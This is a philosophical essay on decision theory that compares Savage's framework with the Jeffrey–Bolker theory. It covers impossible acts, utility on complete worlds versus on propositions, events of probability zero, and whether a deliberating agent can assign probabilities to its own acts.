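On Jeffrey's formula, acting nice has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and acting nasty has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. A follower of Savage can treat the twin's two acts as states, with probabilities that do not depend on your choice. Acting nasty then scores higher whatever those probabilities are, because it gets you 7 instead of 5 if your twin acts nice, and 1 instead of 0 if your twin acts nasty. Broome thinks most people would agree that you should act nasty, so he counts this example against the Jeffrey–Bolker theory as a theory of decision.

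But the twin case supports only a distinction between acts and states, which an agent can draw within a single algebra. Skyrms (1990) treats acts and states as two partitions of the same set of possibilities, assuming that acts do not causally influence states and that an act and a state together determine the payoff. Jeffrey's formula weights each state by its probability given the act, while Savage's uses the state's unconditional probability. An agent who has both partitions can use either formula, and she also has probabilities for her acts.

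A deeper argument for Savage is that his separation of acts and states may be closer to how a decision looks from the inside. In Jeffrey's theory, acts differ from other propositions only in that the agent can make them true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that it is as if she assessed her own options from a third-person perspective, and calls this arguably a weakness. Some of those who deny that a deliberating agent has probabilities for her options count it as an advantage of Savage's theory that it does not include them.

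Yet Savage's theory does not specify where the line between acts and states should go. Suppose a smoker values a long life at 10 and a short one at 0, and smoking adds 1 in either case. If the states are a long life and a short life, smoking scores 1 more than quitting, whatever probabilities she gives them. This is absurd, because smoking shortens lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Savage would need different states, such as the ways her body might respond to smoking. Jeffrey's formula works with the original states. If she gives a long life a probability of 0.8 when she quits and 0.5 when she smokes, quitting is worth 8 and smoking 6.

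The sure-thing principle is plausible only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. The modeller must therefore know which states the agent thinks are independent of her acts before setting up the model. But these are among the beliefs that Savage hoped to derive from her preferences.

### Ranking impossible acts

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) argues that Savage's framework violates austerity, because the agent must rank acts she thinks are impossible, and richness, because she has no beliefs about her own acts.

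The first objection is to what Broome calls the rectangular field assumption: Savage requires the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, whether or not she could perform it. The cook has three acts to choose from, but two states and six outcomes give 6² = 36 functions. Ten states and ten outcomes give 10<sup>10</sup>, or ten billion. Herrmann notes that the full theory has at least as many functions as there are real numbers.

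Some of the cook's 36 functions make no sense. One gives "five-egg omelette, and one good egg wasted" when the sixth egg is rotten, although all five good eggs are in the omelette. The theory's own assumptions lead to such functions. Suppose you like lemonade better on hot days than on cold ones. The outcome "I drink lemonade" would then be better in one state than in another, so state neutrality requires a more detailed outcome, such as "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But the rectangular field assumption then requires an act that gives you lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an internal tension, because the details that make state neutrality plausible make the rectangular field assumption less plausible.

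Other functions are consistent but not credible. Jeffrey's example is a coin toss that decides whether there will be nuclear war or fine weather next week. He was objecting to an earlier theory by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, but Herrmann argues that the same objection applies to Savage. To take the gamble seriously, the agent would have to consider bizarre hypotheses about whoever is offering it. She would also have to revise her beliefs about what causes wars and weather, which would change the probabilities the gamble was meant to measure.

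Bolker complained that it is unreasonable to ask an agent for preferences about "events or lotteries he feels cannot occur". He called this the "Bolker objection", but said it could just as well be called the Jeffrey objection.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* claims that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework avoids such prospects by leaving them out of the algebra. This is true of the gamble, but the algebra contains a similar proposition: "the coin lands heads and there is a war, or it lands tails and the weather is fine". If the agent thinks both parts are possible, she has to rank it. But the proposition describes a coincidence, so she can judge how good the news would be using her ordinary beliefs about coins, wars and weather, without supposing that the coin controls anything.

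### Why a disjunction is not a gamble

This difference affects which preferences are consistent. In the earlier example of war, fine weather and a billion dollars, the order of preference reversed because each proposition kept its own probability. With gambles on such events, the order cannot reverse in this way. Suppose an agent has the following probabilities and desirabilities, and thinks no two of these events can happen together.

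| | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.001 | −1000 |
| Fine weather | 0.5 | 10 |
| A windfall | 0.000001 | 1000 |

She would rather have the windfall than fine weather. She compares two gambles on a fair coin. Both give war on heads, but on tails one gives fine weather and the other gives the windfall. The first is worth 0.5 × (−1000) + 0.5 × 10 = −495, and the second is worth 0.5 × (−1000) + 0.5 × 1000 = 0. Since the gambles differ only on tails, the sure-thing principle requires her to prefer the second.

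With disjunctions, the preference is reversed:

U(war or fine weather) = (0.001 × −1000 + 0.5 × 10) / 0.501 ≈ 8

U(war or windfall) = (0.001 × −1000 + 0.000001 × 1000) / 0.001001 ≈ −998

In theories based on gambles, the independence axiom requires that an agent prefer L to M exactly when she prefers a gamble between L and N to a gamble between M and N at the same odds. Herrmann considers an analogue for mutually exclusive propositions, on which she prefers L to M exactly when she prefers "L or N" to "M or N". The example shows that this analogue can fail. It holds when L and M are equally likely, because the two disjunctions then give N the same weight. A coin-flip gamble creates this equality artificially, since tails has a probability of one half whatever the prize.

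The sure-thing principle can still be right about gambles, but someone who treats "or" as a gamble will draw the wrong conclusions about the agent's values. If she prefers "war or fine weather" to "war or windfall", they might conclude that she prefers fine weather to a windfall, when her preference reflects how unlikely she thinks the windfall is.

### No beliefs about one's own acts

The richness charge is that Savage's model limits what the cook can have attitudes to. She has probabilities for states but not for acts, and for outcomes only given an act. She can want a six-egg omelette, but the model assigns no desirability to the egg's being good.

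Elliott shows that this restriction extends to every proposition that depends on the agent's choice. Savage divides the possible worlds into states, and each state contains some worlds in which the cook breaks the egg and some in which she does not. Savage assigns probabilities only to sets of states, and no set of states contains exactly the worlds in which she breaks the egg, so the proposition that she breaks it has no probability. Elliott is confident that he will eat dinner tomorrow, but Savage's model cannot represent this belief because whether he eats depends partly on him.

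Making the states depend on the acts does not solve the problem. Elliott points out that "I break the egg" has no probability if there is even one state in which the cook might or might not break the egg. If there were no such state, each state would settle what she does, and she could not compare the outcomes of different acts in the same state. The restriction therefore comes from treating acts as functions from states to outcomes. Elliott finds it in most theories that do this, including many that reject expected utility.

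Herrmann adds that Savage's model leaves out how the agent comes to believe that she can perform certain acts. If she learned that she could start a war by tossing a coin, she would have to rethink much else that she believes. Adding probabilities for acts would not explain how she reasons about what she can do, and Jeffrey's framework does not explain it either.

### Putting the agent into the states

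A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* replies that a Savage model can be rich if we define its terms broadly. On this reading, an action is whatever the agent ranks, even if it isn't an external act, and a state is whatever combines with an action to give an outcome, even if it isn't literally a state of the world.

This works up to a point. The walker with the umbrella can include her own forgetfulness in the states, along with the rain. When deciding what to do today, she can also include what she will choose tomorrow. Her model then includes probabilities for many propositions about herself.

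The difficulty is with the choice she is making now. If she divides each weather state in two, according to whether she takes the umbrella, the rectangular field assumption requires the act of taking it to have an outcome in the state "it rains and I leave the umbrella". No outcome is compatible with both that act and that state. Dividing the states lets her have beliefs about her act, but it also requires her to rank additional impossible acts.

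The economists Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues raise a related problem for Savage's theory in *States and Contingencies*. They argue that when states resolve all uncertainty, the agent's preferences may no longer be observable. They propose replacing states with contingencies, which can leave some things unsettled. An earlier version, *States and Eventualities*, describes Savage's states as implicitly independent of the process by which an observer learns the agent's preferences. This independence keeps the choices observable by leaving them out of the states, so it gives up the richness that the commenter wanted.

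Elliott also considers leaving Savage's states alone and instead extending the agent's probabilities to propositions about her acts. He finds that her preferences over acts place no interesting constraints on the added beliefs. Many extensions fit the same preferences, and some break the laws of probability. She can have beliefs about her acts, but Savage's proof of a unique probability does not cover them. A theorist would need further evidence to determine those beliefs, much as Joyce adds a confidence ranking to Jeffrey's preferences.

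### Acts as a measuring device

Savage's defenders can also say that his acts are only a measuring device. The cook can rank the act of making a six-egg omelette with a rotten egg without believing that anyone could do it, and her rankings reveal her probabilities. Herrmann himself describes Savage's theory as a way to measure belief and desire from very idealised behaviour. The philosopher James Dreier has argued that the nonsensical acts are not a very important problem.

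This reply shows that Savage need not attribute absurd beliefs to anyone. But a gamble used to measure beliefs should not change them, which was Jeffrey's worry about the coin. If the agent takes the gamble seriously, her beliefs about war change, and her answer reflects the new beliefs. If she does not, she can still work out an answer from her probabilities and utilities, but she needs to know her probabilities first, so the theorist might as well ask for them.

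The reply works much better for ordinary bets. A bookmaker can offer £10 if it rains without changing anyone's beliefs about whether it will rain. Savage's theory also needs fewer strange acts than he supposed. He assumed that every outcome has a constant act, which gives that outcome in every state. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (2018), show that two constant acts are enough, as long as the agent is not indifferent between them and the theory assigns utilities only to finite gambles.

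This answers part of the austerity charge. But the prizes must still be equally good in every state, and £10, for example, is worth little after a nuclear war. It also doesn't give the cook beliefs about her own acts.

The rectangular field assumption is not needed for a unique probability either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report that the philosopher Richard Bradley obtained a result similar to Savage's without it, by adding structure to the things the agent ranks. In earlier work, Bradley added conditionals such as "if it rains, I will get wet" to Jeffrey's algebra. With some further axioms, this also gives a unique probability. A defender of Savage therefore cannot say that measuring belief requires ranking every function.

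Another version of the reply is that Savage's probabilities are only a partial model, which describes the cook's beliefs about the egg and leaves open what she believes about herself. Elliott doubts that the two can be separated this way. If something other than her preferences determines her beliefs about her acts, it is hard to see why it would not also affect her beliefs about eggs. But if it does, her preferences alone no longer determine even the beliefs that Savage set out to measure. A partial model may still be enough for a modeller who needs only the beliefs about eggs, but it is not enough for Herrmann's purposes, because richness requires the model to include the cook's beliefs about herself.

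### How much structure each theory needs

The commenter who wanted to stretch Savage's terms also objects that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory requires not just a preference ordering but a more structured and "theory-laden" set of objects to order. This is partly right. Savage's outcomes can be any set, whereas Jeffrey's propositions must include every combination formed with "not", "and" and "or". An agent who can rank war against a windfall must also rank "war or a windfall", even if she has never considered it.

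Elliott suspects that theorists who want to define belief through preference may do little better with Jeffrey's theorem than with Savage's. The objection is stronger against them than against someone who wants a framework for describing beliefs and values the agent already has.

But Savage's theory requires a great deal of structure too, since the agent has to rank every function from states to outcomes. With ten states and ten outcomes, there are 10<sup>10</sup> of these acts, whatever she believes. Herrmann describes Jeffrey's set of objects as "in a sense, much smaller", but whether it contains fewer objects depends on which of the 100 combinations of a state and an outcome she thinks are possible. If she thinks they all are, she has to rank 2<sup>100</sup> − 1 propositions, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. If she thinks each state can have only one outcome, she has to rank just 2<sup>10</sup>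 − 1 = 1,023.

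## Whether value needs complete worlds

Those counts treated each combination of a state and an outcome as a finest possibility, and every proposition as a set of them. Within such a model a finest possibility is a complete world. Schwarz calls an agent's desirabilities for worlds her "basic values". If there are finitely many worlds, her basic values and her probabilities together determine the desirability of every proposition:

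U(A) = Σ V(w) P(w|A),

where V(w) is the value of the world w and the sum runs over all the worlds.

An atomless algebra has no finest possibilities, so this formula has nothing to sum over. Demski takes this as a sign that an agent can have values without valuing any complete world. Herrmann thinks people have overstated its importance.

### Reductive utility

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* begins by describing reductive utility, the view it opposes. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about which physical configuration of the universe is actual, and her preferences come from a function that assigns each configuration a number. The function must also be computable, which raises separate problems.

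The first part assumes a familiar picture of physics, in which there is some basic stuff, such as quarks or vibrating strings, and there are basic statements about it, such as where each particle is. These statements are logically independent of one another, and together they determine everything else. On this view, an agent who wonders whether it will rain is wondering which of many arrangements of particles she lives in. The view can allow her some further beliefs, for example about where in the universe she is.

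The second part lets people care about things they will never observe. If the walker lends her umbrella to a stranger, she can want him to get home dry even though she will never find out whether he did. An agent whose preferences depend only on its own observations cannot want this. Standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect a reward signal, describes such agents, and Demski considers the difference important.

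Both parts have drawbacks. If someone values beauty or consciousness, her utility function has to identify them from an arrangement of quarks, so it must contain something like a beauty detector. And because any moral facts must follow from the physical ones, she can have no remaining doubt about how good things are once she knows all the physical facts.

Demski admits that he may be attacking a straw man, since he had never seen anyone defend the whole view in writing. But he wrote the essay in response to a fellow researcher who had said something close to it. Ben Pace, who later reviewed the essay, reported that he had held the view and relied on it when discussing Bayesian reasoning.

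### Starting from what the agent can think about

Demski proposes starting with the agent instead of the universe. Her beliefs can be about anything she can think about. She infers tables and chairs from what she sees and feels, and she infers quarks the same way, in more steps. Neither kind of thing is more basic as an object of belief. She can therefore give a probability and a desirability to "I get home dry" without translating it into physics.

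On this approach, a world would be a maximally specific event, one that no further detail could divide. The approach does not require such events to exist. Perhaps every description leaves out something that a longer one could mention. The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms assume this, although Demski notes that Jeffrey does not seem committed to it philosophically. Demski compares the approach to pointless topology, which studies regions of space without assuming that they consist of points.

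The same reversal applies to value. A believer in reductive utility starts with the utilities of worlds and defines the desirability of an event as their average. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory starts with the desirabilities of events, which must satisfy the averaging rule to be coherent. Demski thinks this is also more plausible as psychology. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

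The point about tables and quarks is a good objection to the physical part of reductive utility, but not to complete worlds. Herrmann's worlds are only those that seem possible to the agent. If the agent has not worked out whether a mathematical claim is true, it is true in some of these worlds and false in others. The proposition "there is a table here" is a set of such worlds, just as "there is a quark here" is.

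Moral uncertainty illustrates the difference. Suppose someone knows every physical fact about a fish on a hook and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its pain matters morally. She values the situation at −10 if the pain matters and at 0 if it does not. The full physical description then has a desirability of −5, and the moral question divides it into two more specific possibilities. Reductive utility cannot represent her doubt unless physics settles the moral question. But someone who wants to keep complete worlds can let them include the moral facts.

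In a later comment Demski conceded that he had combined three points in one contrast, which he called "a false dichotomy for illustration": that we can define beliefs directly on events, that we can define utility on events too, and that an uncomputable utility function looks less strange once we think of utility as a set of coherent expectations. In explaining the third point he mentioned an "underlying function on worlds" that would justify the expectations, so by then he was not claiming that the framework excludes such a function.

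This leaves it unclear in what sense the theory does without worlds. As Demski says, it can be stated without them. Bolker's axioms concern propositions and their combinations, and the desirability formula sums over any partition the agent likes. Even so, it might still be possible to recover worlds, and a utility function on them, from the agent's attitudes to propositions. Whether the agent herself has to evaluate worlds is a further question.

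### Getting the worlds back

In 1936 the mathematician Marshall Stone showed that every Boolean algebra, atomless or not, behaves like a collection of sets of points. The points are ultrafilters. An ultrafilter is a set of propositions that

- contains exactly one of A and ¬A, for every A;
- contains A ∧ B whenever it contains both A and B;
- contains everything that any of its members implies;
- does not contain ⊥.

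An ultrafilter is therefore a consistent choice between each proposition in the algebra and its negation. If we match each proposition with the set of ultrafilters that contain it, "not" becomes complement, "and" becomes intersection and "or" becomes union. Cosyns (2026), in *On the foundations of logic and probability, I. Modal sentential calculi*, applies the theorem to algebras of sentences. The ultrafilters of these algebras, called maximal filters in the paper, have the role that possible worlds usually have.

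An atomless algebra has no finest propositions, but it still has points, which are its ultrafilters. This is possible because a point is different from a proposition true only at that point. The algebra has ultrafilters even though it contains no proposition true at exactly one of them. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Elementary events* draws the same distinction for ordinary probability theory.

These worlds are strange, however, because in a complete atomless algebra the conjunction of all an ultrafilter's members is ⊥, the impossible proposition. On the spinner, for example, some ultrafilters contain the regions between 0.3 and 0.4, between 0.3 and 0.31, between 0.3 and 0.301, and so on. The conjunction of the whole sequence has no width, so in the algebra it is ⊥. Any finite number of an ultrafilter's members are compatible, yet the agent regards all of them together as impossible. Stone's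 theorem also relies on a form of the axiom of choice, so it proves that ultrafilters exist without giving a way to construct one.

Infinite disjunctions cause a related complication. Suppose we divide the dial into its first half, the next quarter, the next eighth and so on. One of these regions must contain the pointer, so their disjunction is ⊤. But some ultrafilters contain the negation of every region, so the union of the regions misses some points. These points have a total probability of zero, since the probabilities of the regions add up to 1. A later result, the Loomis–Sikorski theorem, repairs the match by ignoring negligible sets of this kind.

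Probability carries over as well. *Model theory of probability spaces* (2023) reports that an algebra meeting two conditions comes from an ordinary probability space, in which events are sets of points, once we treat events that differ only by a set of probability zero as the same event. The algebra must contain the disjunction of any infinite sequence of its members, and its probability must add up over such sequences and be zero only for ⊥. Bolker's theorem guarantees both conditions.

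### Recovering the utilities

The agent's values come back too. Since only ⊥ has probability zero, v (probability times desirability) is zero wherever P is. A standard result of measure theory, the Radon–Nikodym theorem, then provides a function u on the points, called the density of v with respect to P, such that

v(A) = ∫<sub>A</sub> u dP, and so U(A) = (1 / P(A)) ∫<sub>A</sub> u dP.

The desirability of A is the average of u over the points at which A is true. This is the infinite version of Schwarz's formula, with u taking the place of a utility function on worlds.

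Suppose a pointer on a dial stops somewhere between 0 and 1, the probability that it stops in any region equals the region's width, and the agent wins as many pounds as the pointer shows. She values each region at her expected winnings given that the pointer stops there.

| News about the pointer | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| It stops between 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| It stops between 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
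| It stops between 0.3 and 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.305 |
| It stops between 0.3 and 0.301 | 0.001 | 0.3005 |

As the region shrinks, its desirability approaches 0.3, the value of u at that position. The agent's values for regions were enough to determine this, so she never had to say what she thought of the pointer stopping at exactly 0.3.

We can find u without mentioning points. For any number x, the algebra contains a proposition E<sub>x</sub> such that every way for it to be true has a desirability of at least x, and every way for it to be false has a desirability of at most x. On the dial, E<sub>0.3</sub> is "the pointer stops beyond 0.3". In effect, E<sub>x</sub> means "things are worth at least x", and together these propositions contain the same information as u. To prove that E<sub>x</sub> exists, we apply another standard theorem, Hahn's, to v − xP, which is Bolker's function J with its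 sign reversed.

So worlds and their utilities can be recovered from the theory as Bolker stated it. Given his axioms, there is always a probability space and utility function underlying the agent's desirabilities, contrary to what one review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* says. Herrmann makes the same point in a footnote, where he calls the philosophical implications of atomlessness "over-sold" and gives the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* as an example. He adds that Jeffrey himself wrote down a utility function on possible worlds in *A note on the kinematics of preference* (1977).

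### How much comes back

The recovered function is less definite than the one reductive utility begins with. If we change u at exactly 0.3 from 0.3 to minus one million, no region's desirability changes, because a single position adds nothing to an average. The agent's attitudes therefore determine u only up to sets of probability zero, and we cannot infer from them whether she would regard that exact position as a catastrophe.

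The agent's beliefs and preferences also don't determine which worlds there are. If we delete every fractional position from the dial, the remaining regions have the same widths and form the same algebra. Stone's ultrafilters give another set of points for it, with a great many ultrafilters for each position on the dial. A physicist who held that the universe has a definite set of possible configurations could not infer that set from the agent's beliefs and preferences.

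An agent's preferences alone may also fail to determine u and P, because Bolker's uniqueness theorem allows several pairs to fit them. This problem disappears once we know her beliefs.

The recovery also depends on the continuity axiom, which can look like a technicality. Consider a gambler who starts with £1 and stakes everything on heads at every toss of a fair coin, at even odds, forever. Her algebra contains only propositions about finitely many tosses. It is atomless, because one can always divide a proposition by asking about a later toss, but it is not complete. She values each piece of news at the fortune it leads her to expect:

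- the news that the first n tosses all land heads is worth 2<sup>n</sup>;
- the news that at least one of the first n tosses lands tails is worth 0;
- ⊤, which is no news at all, is worth 1.

These values satisfy the averaging rule. Stone's theorem still provides worlds, which here are the infinite sequences of heads and tails. But no utility function on those sequences yields the gambler's values as averages. Every sequence with a tail ruins her, so it must be worth 0. The only other sequence is all heads, which has probability zero, so its utility cannot affect the average. The average over all the sequences is therefore 0, but she values ⊤ at 1.

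Bolker's continuity axiom excludes the gambler. As n grows, "at least one of the first n tosses lands tails" approaches ⊤, yet its desirability stays at 0 and jumps to 1 only at the limit. Someone who wants values on events that no function on worlds could produce must therefore give up continuity, and atomlessness alone does not help. It is doubtful that giving up continuity is worthwhile in the gambler's case. Her values for finite news are consistent, but she is almost certain to end with nothing, and it is hard to say what her expected pound consists of.

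### Events of probability zero

The recovered function is indefinite on sets of probability zero because the algebra has no such propositions apart from ⊥. Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms made sets of points the standard basis of probability theory, but he wrote about algebras that avoid such sets in a 1948 paper, which Jeffrey translated into English as *Complete metric Boolean Algebras* (1995). According to *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Kolmogorov recommended this approach because it avoids the difficulties that events of probability zero create.

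One such difficulty is mathematical. We can measure the distance between two propositions by the probability that exactly one of them is true. In an ordinary probability space, two different events are at distance zero if they differ only by a set of probability zero. Treating such events as one proposition makes this measure a genuine distance, which is what "metric" means in the title.

Another difficulty is that an agent may have no definite attitude to an event of probability zero. Suppose two dials, each numbered from 0 to 1, are spun, and the agent again wins as many pounds as the first pointer shows. The probability that both pointers stop at exactly the same number is zero. If she learns that the two numbers differ by less than some tiny amount, she expects to win about £0.50, however tiny the amount. If she learns instead that they differ by less than some tiny percentage of the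 second number, she expects about £0.67, because the percentage allows a wider gap when the numbers are high, which makes high numbers more likely. As the amount or percentage shrinks, both conditions narrow to the event that the numbers are equal, so her attitudes to events of positive probability give that event no single desirability. This is a version of Borel's paradox, and it is a good reason not to require her to rank the event.

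The usual way to leave these events out is to start with sets of points and then ignore the negligible ones. *On the foundations of logic and probability, II. Modal probability spaces* (2026), Cosyns's sequel, describes this as mathematically convenient but no solution to the problem that such sets exist. Cosyns instead starts with an algebra of sentences and then adds Stone's points, so the set of points that corresponds to a sentence has probability zero only if it is empty. Other sets of probability zero remain, but no sentence corresponds to them. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) likewise defines a measure on a Boolean algebra to be zero for the impossible element and no other.

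This suits Bolker's theory, which also starts with the algebra. But it does not answer the objection, raised by a reader of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, that events with probability zero can still happen. The reader's example was the exact value of a constant of nature.

An atomless algebra can contain such events, although another commenter replied that Kolmogorov's atomless system rules them out. Take the regions of the dial as before, but let the agent be certain that the pointer will stop in the upper half. The algebra is still atomless, and "the pointer stops in the lower half" is a proposition in it with probability zero. In Bolker's theory, the averaging axiom rules such events out by requiring positive probabilities.

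That requirement limits what an agent can regard as possible. Fewer than ten mutually exclusive propositions can each have a probability above 1/10, fewer than a hundred can each have one above 1/100, and so on. One could therefore put any set of mutually exclusive propositions in a list, though the list might be infinite. But the exact positions on a dial are too numerous for even an infinite list, as Georg Cantor proved. An agent who regards each position as a real possibility cannot give them all positive probability, so the Jeffrey–Bolker theory cannot describe her fully.

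The loss is smaller than it sounds. She could only measure the constant to within a range. The theory also allows any exact value to which she gives positive probability. If she has a theoretical reason to give a probability of 0.2 to the constant's being exactly 2, that proposition belongs in her algebra, and she can divide it further according to the weather. The theory leaves out only the exact values that she thinks possible but gives probability zero. She can surely think about them, so on a strict reading of richness their absence is a defect. Austerity favors leaving them out only if she agrees that probability zero means impossible, and the reader who raised the objection did not agree.

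### What the agent has to evaluate

Even when a utility function on worlds exists, the agent can form her preferences without consulting it. In the dial example, the function came from her attitudes to regions, and no proposition in her algebra describes a single point. The walker can value staying dry without an opinion about any complete history of the universe. Demski is right about this, and it matters more to an agent inside the world than whether a mathematician can construct the points afterwards.

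A defender of reductive utility could answer that worlds are useful because they keep the agent consistent. If an agent gives every world a probability and a value, and averages over worlds to value propositions, her desirabilities satisfy the axioms automatically. If she values propositions directly, she has to check those values against one another, and Demski concedes that staying coherent can be very difficult. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 combinations of answers but about 10<sup>308</sup> propositions, and an agent with a probability and a value for each combination can work out all the rest.

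But these combinations are not complete worlds. Each leaves an eleventh question open, and its value is already an average over the possible answers. In the walker's table, taking the umbrella in the rain was worth 5. If she considers the wind, she may find that it is worth 3 on a windy day and 7 on a calm one, each equally likely. The average is still 5, so none of her other values has to change. The same averaging rule holds for any partition, so she can stop dividing the possibilities when she has no more questions to consider.

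The algebra of Bolker's idealised agent is complete, so it contains propositions such as E<sub>x</sub>, which is true just where every further detail would leave things worth at least x. She has to rank these propositions too. Although she never assigns a value to a world, she must therefore have attitudes to propositions that sort the worlds by value, which is nearly as demanding. An agent whose algebra is built from finitely many questions at a time, like the gambler's, doesn't need such attitudes. But Bolker's theorem doesn't cover that kind of algebra, so her probabilities and desirabilities have to be assumed at the start rather than derived from her preferences.

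## Whether an agent can have probabilities for its own acts

Bolker's theory requires an agent to rank every proposition in her algebra, including propositions about what she is now deciding to do. In the walker's table, for example, "I take the umbrella" had a probability of 0.5. According to Herrmann, Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things one can bring about as one pleases. The philosopher Alan Hájek disagrees in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He ends the paper by saying that he will now have a glass of wine and is highly confident, but not certain, that he will choose the red.

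If Spohn is right, the walker has no probability for taking her umbrella while she is deciding whether to take it. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory then attributes to her a belief she cannot have, or at least has no use for.

### The case for leaving act probabilities out

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the view that deliberation crowds out self-prediction. On the weak version, an agent who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1. Jeffrey accepted a form of this. On the strong version, she gives her options no probabilities at all. Spohn defends the strong version, as does Levi in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007).

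Spohn's main reason, as he explains in a talk, is parsimony. A person deliberating assumes that she can take any of her options and works out which is best. The probability that she will take an option does not help her do this, so a model of her decision should not contain it. In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn infers from this principle that acts have no causes in the agent's perspective. He relies on the standard theory of causal networks, in which an arrow from one event to another represents how the probability of the second depends on the first. An act with no probability has no arrows pointing to it, so it can be evidence only for its own effects. In Lewis's case of the twins, your acting nice would then be no evidence about what your twin will do, and you should act nasty.

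Spohn accepts that acts have causes. An observer can explain why the walker took her umbrella by citing her beliefs and desires, and perhaps her physical state. But Spohn thinks that the practical perspective of someone deciding and the theoretical perspective of an observer are equally basic, and that neither can replace the other. This is a serious challenge to Herrmann. If Spohn is right, the walker herself separates her acts from the world whenever she decides, so the separation is part of her own viewpoint rather than something a modeller imposes on her, as it had seemed.

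*Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives another reason to keep the two perspectives apart. Suppose neuroscientists put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts, and tell you they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You can predict the walk without deciding to take it. A decision also gives you a view of your future, but you base that view on your reasons for acting, not on evidence of what is likely. The example shows that predicting and deciding are different, but not that nobody can do both at once.

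The philosopher Huw Price has argued that a deliberating agent has no evidence about how she will choose. Hájek replies that she usually has more evidence than anyone else. She knows what she chose in similar situations, which an observer might also know, and she may notice a slight inclination, for example towards red wine, that nobody else can detect.

### Betting rates that collapse

In his first argument, Levi identifies probabilities with betting rates. Suppose you would pay at most 60p for a bet that pays £1 if it rains. Your betting rate for rain is then 0.6, and on this view so is your probability.

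Suppose a friend offers the walker a bet that she will take her umbrella. It costs p and pays 1 if she takes it, in the same units as her utilities. As before, taking the umbrella is worth 5 to her and leaving it is worth 4, so she now has four options:

- take the umbrella and buy the bet, worth 5 + 1 − p;
- take the umbrella and refuse the bet, worth 5;
- leave the umbrella and buy the bet, worth 4 − p;
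- leave the umbrella and refuse the bet, worth 4.

She does best to take the umbrella and buy the bet at any price below the full prize of 1, so her betting rate for taking the umbrella is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she must be certain that she will take it and give leaving it a probability of 0, just because she prefers taking it.

Rabinowicz replies that this shows only that she would buy the bet in combination with taking the umbrella. To measure her belief, we need to know whether she would buy the bet considered on its own. He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he has any doubt that he will change lanes. Levi answers that the walker cannot have such doubts, because the act and the bet are both under her control. If she considered the bet on its own, she would be treating the umbrella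 as something not up to her, and would no longer be deliberating about it.

Levi is right that the friend's offer creates a single combined choice. But a walker who has settled on taking the umbrella and buying the bet has finished deliberating. According to Herrmann, Joyce made this objection in 2002, arguing that we can't infer an agent's beliefs during deliberation from her certainty at the end of it.

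Levi acknowledges that his argument holds only if probabilities are betting rates, and Hájek gives a good reason to doubt that they are. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop sharply. He had his original confidence even though the bet is a bad way to measure it.

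### Bets that change the choice

Spohn's own betting argument starts instead from the observation that whether a bet on rain is worth buying depends on its odds, while for a bet on your own act it depends on the net gain, the prize minus the price. Suppose the friend now offers the walker bets that pay if she *leaves* her umbrella.

| Price | Prize | Price ÷ prize | Value of leaving the umbrella with the bet | Her best choice |
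|---|---|---|---|---|
| no bet | – | – | 4 | take the umbrella |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 4.4 | refuse the bet and take the umbrella |
| 3 | 5 | 0.6 | 6 | buy the bet and leave the umbrella |
| 98 | 100 | 0.98 | 6 | buy the bet and leave the umbrella |

Without a bet, leaving the umbrella is worth 1 less than taking it, but any bet with a net gain above 1 reverses this. The bets that cost 0.6 and 3 have the same odds, yet she refuses the first and buys the second. She also buys the bet that costs 98, although only someone at least 98 per cent sure of rain would buy a bet on rain at those odds. No single betting rate fits these choices, so Spohn concludes that she has no betting rate for leaving the umbrella, and therefore no probability for it.

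Rabinowicz points out that the argument takes for granted that she will leave the umbrella once she has bought the bet. If she buys the bet that costs 3 and then takes the umbrella, she ends up with 5 − 3 = 2. So if she is not sure what she will do, the bet is worth buying only if she thinks the probability that she would leave the umbrella is above 0.75, since 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. For the bet that costs 98, she would need to be about 99 per cent sure. Her willingness to bet therefore depends on how likely she thinks she is to leave the umbrella, which is what Spohn wanted to exclude. He could remove her doubt by assuming she is certain that she will act rationally. But if she can work out which act is rational, she would then be certain what she will do, and even the weak version of the thesis forbids that.

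Rabinowicz also constructs a better argument for Spohn, which does not need this certainty. Before the friend's offer, the walker thinks she will probably take the umbrella. When he offers the bet that costs 3, she comes to think she will probably leave the umbrella. The offer has changed the probability we wanted to measure, so we cannot infer it from her betting rate.

He objects that this argument would also rule out probabilities for her future acts, which Levi thinks she can have. Offering her a bet today on whether she will take an umbrella next Tuesday would also change what she expects to do on Tuesday. A defender might reply that we could measure these probabilities with a bet that she forgets as soon as she buys it, so that it has no effect on her on Tuesday. This would not work for the choice she is making now, because she has no time to forget.

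That reply distinguishes present acts from future ones, but only in whether bets can measure the agent's probabilities for them. A thermometer that warms a drop of water gives a poor measurement of the drop's earlier temperature, but the drop still had one. Jeffrey's gamble on war and weather interfered with beliefs in the same way.

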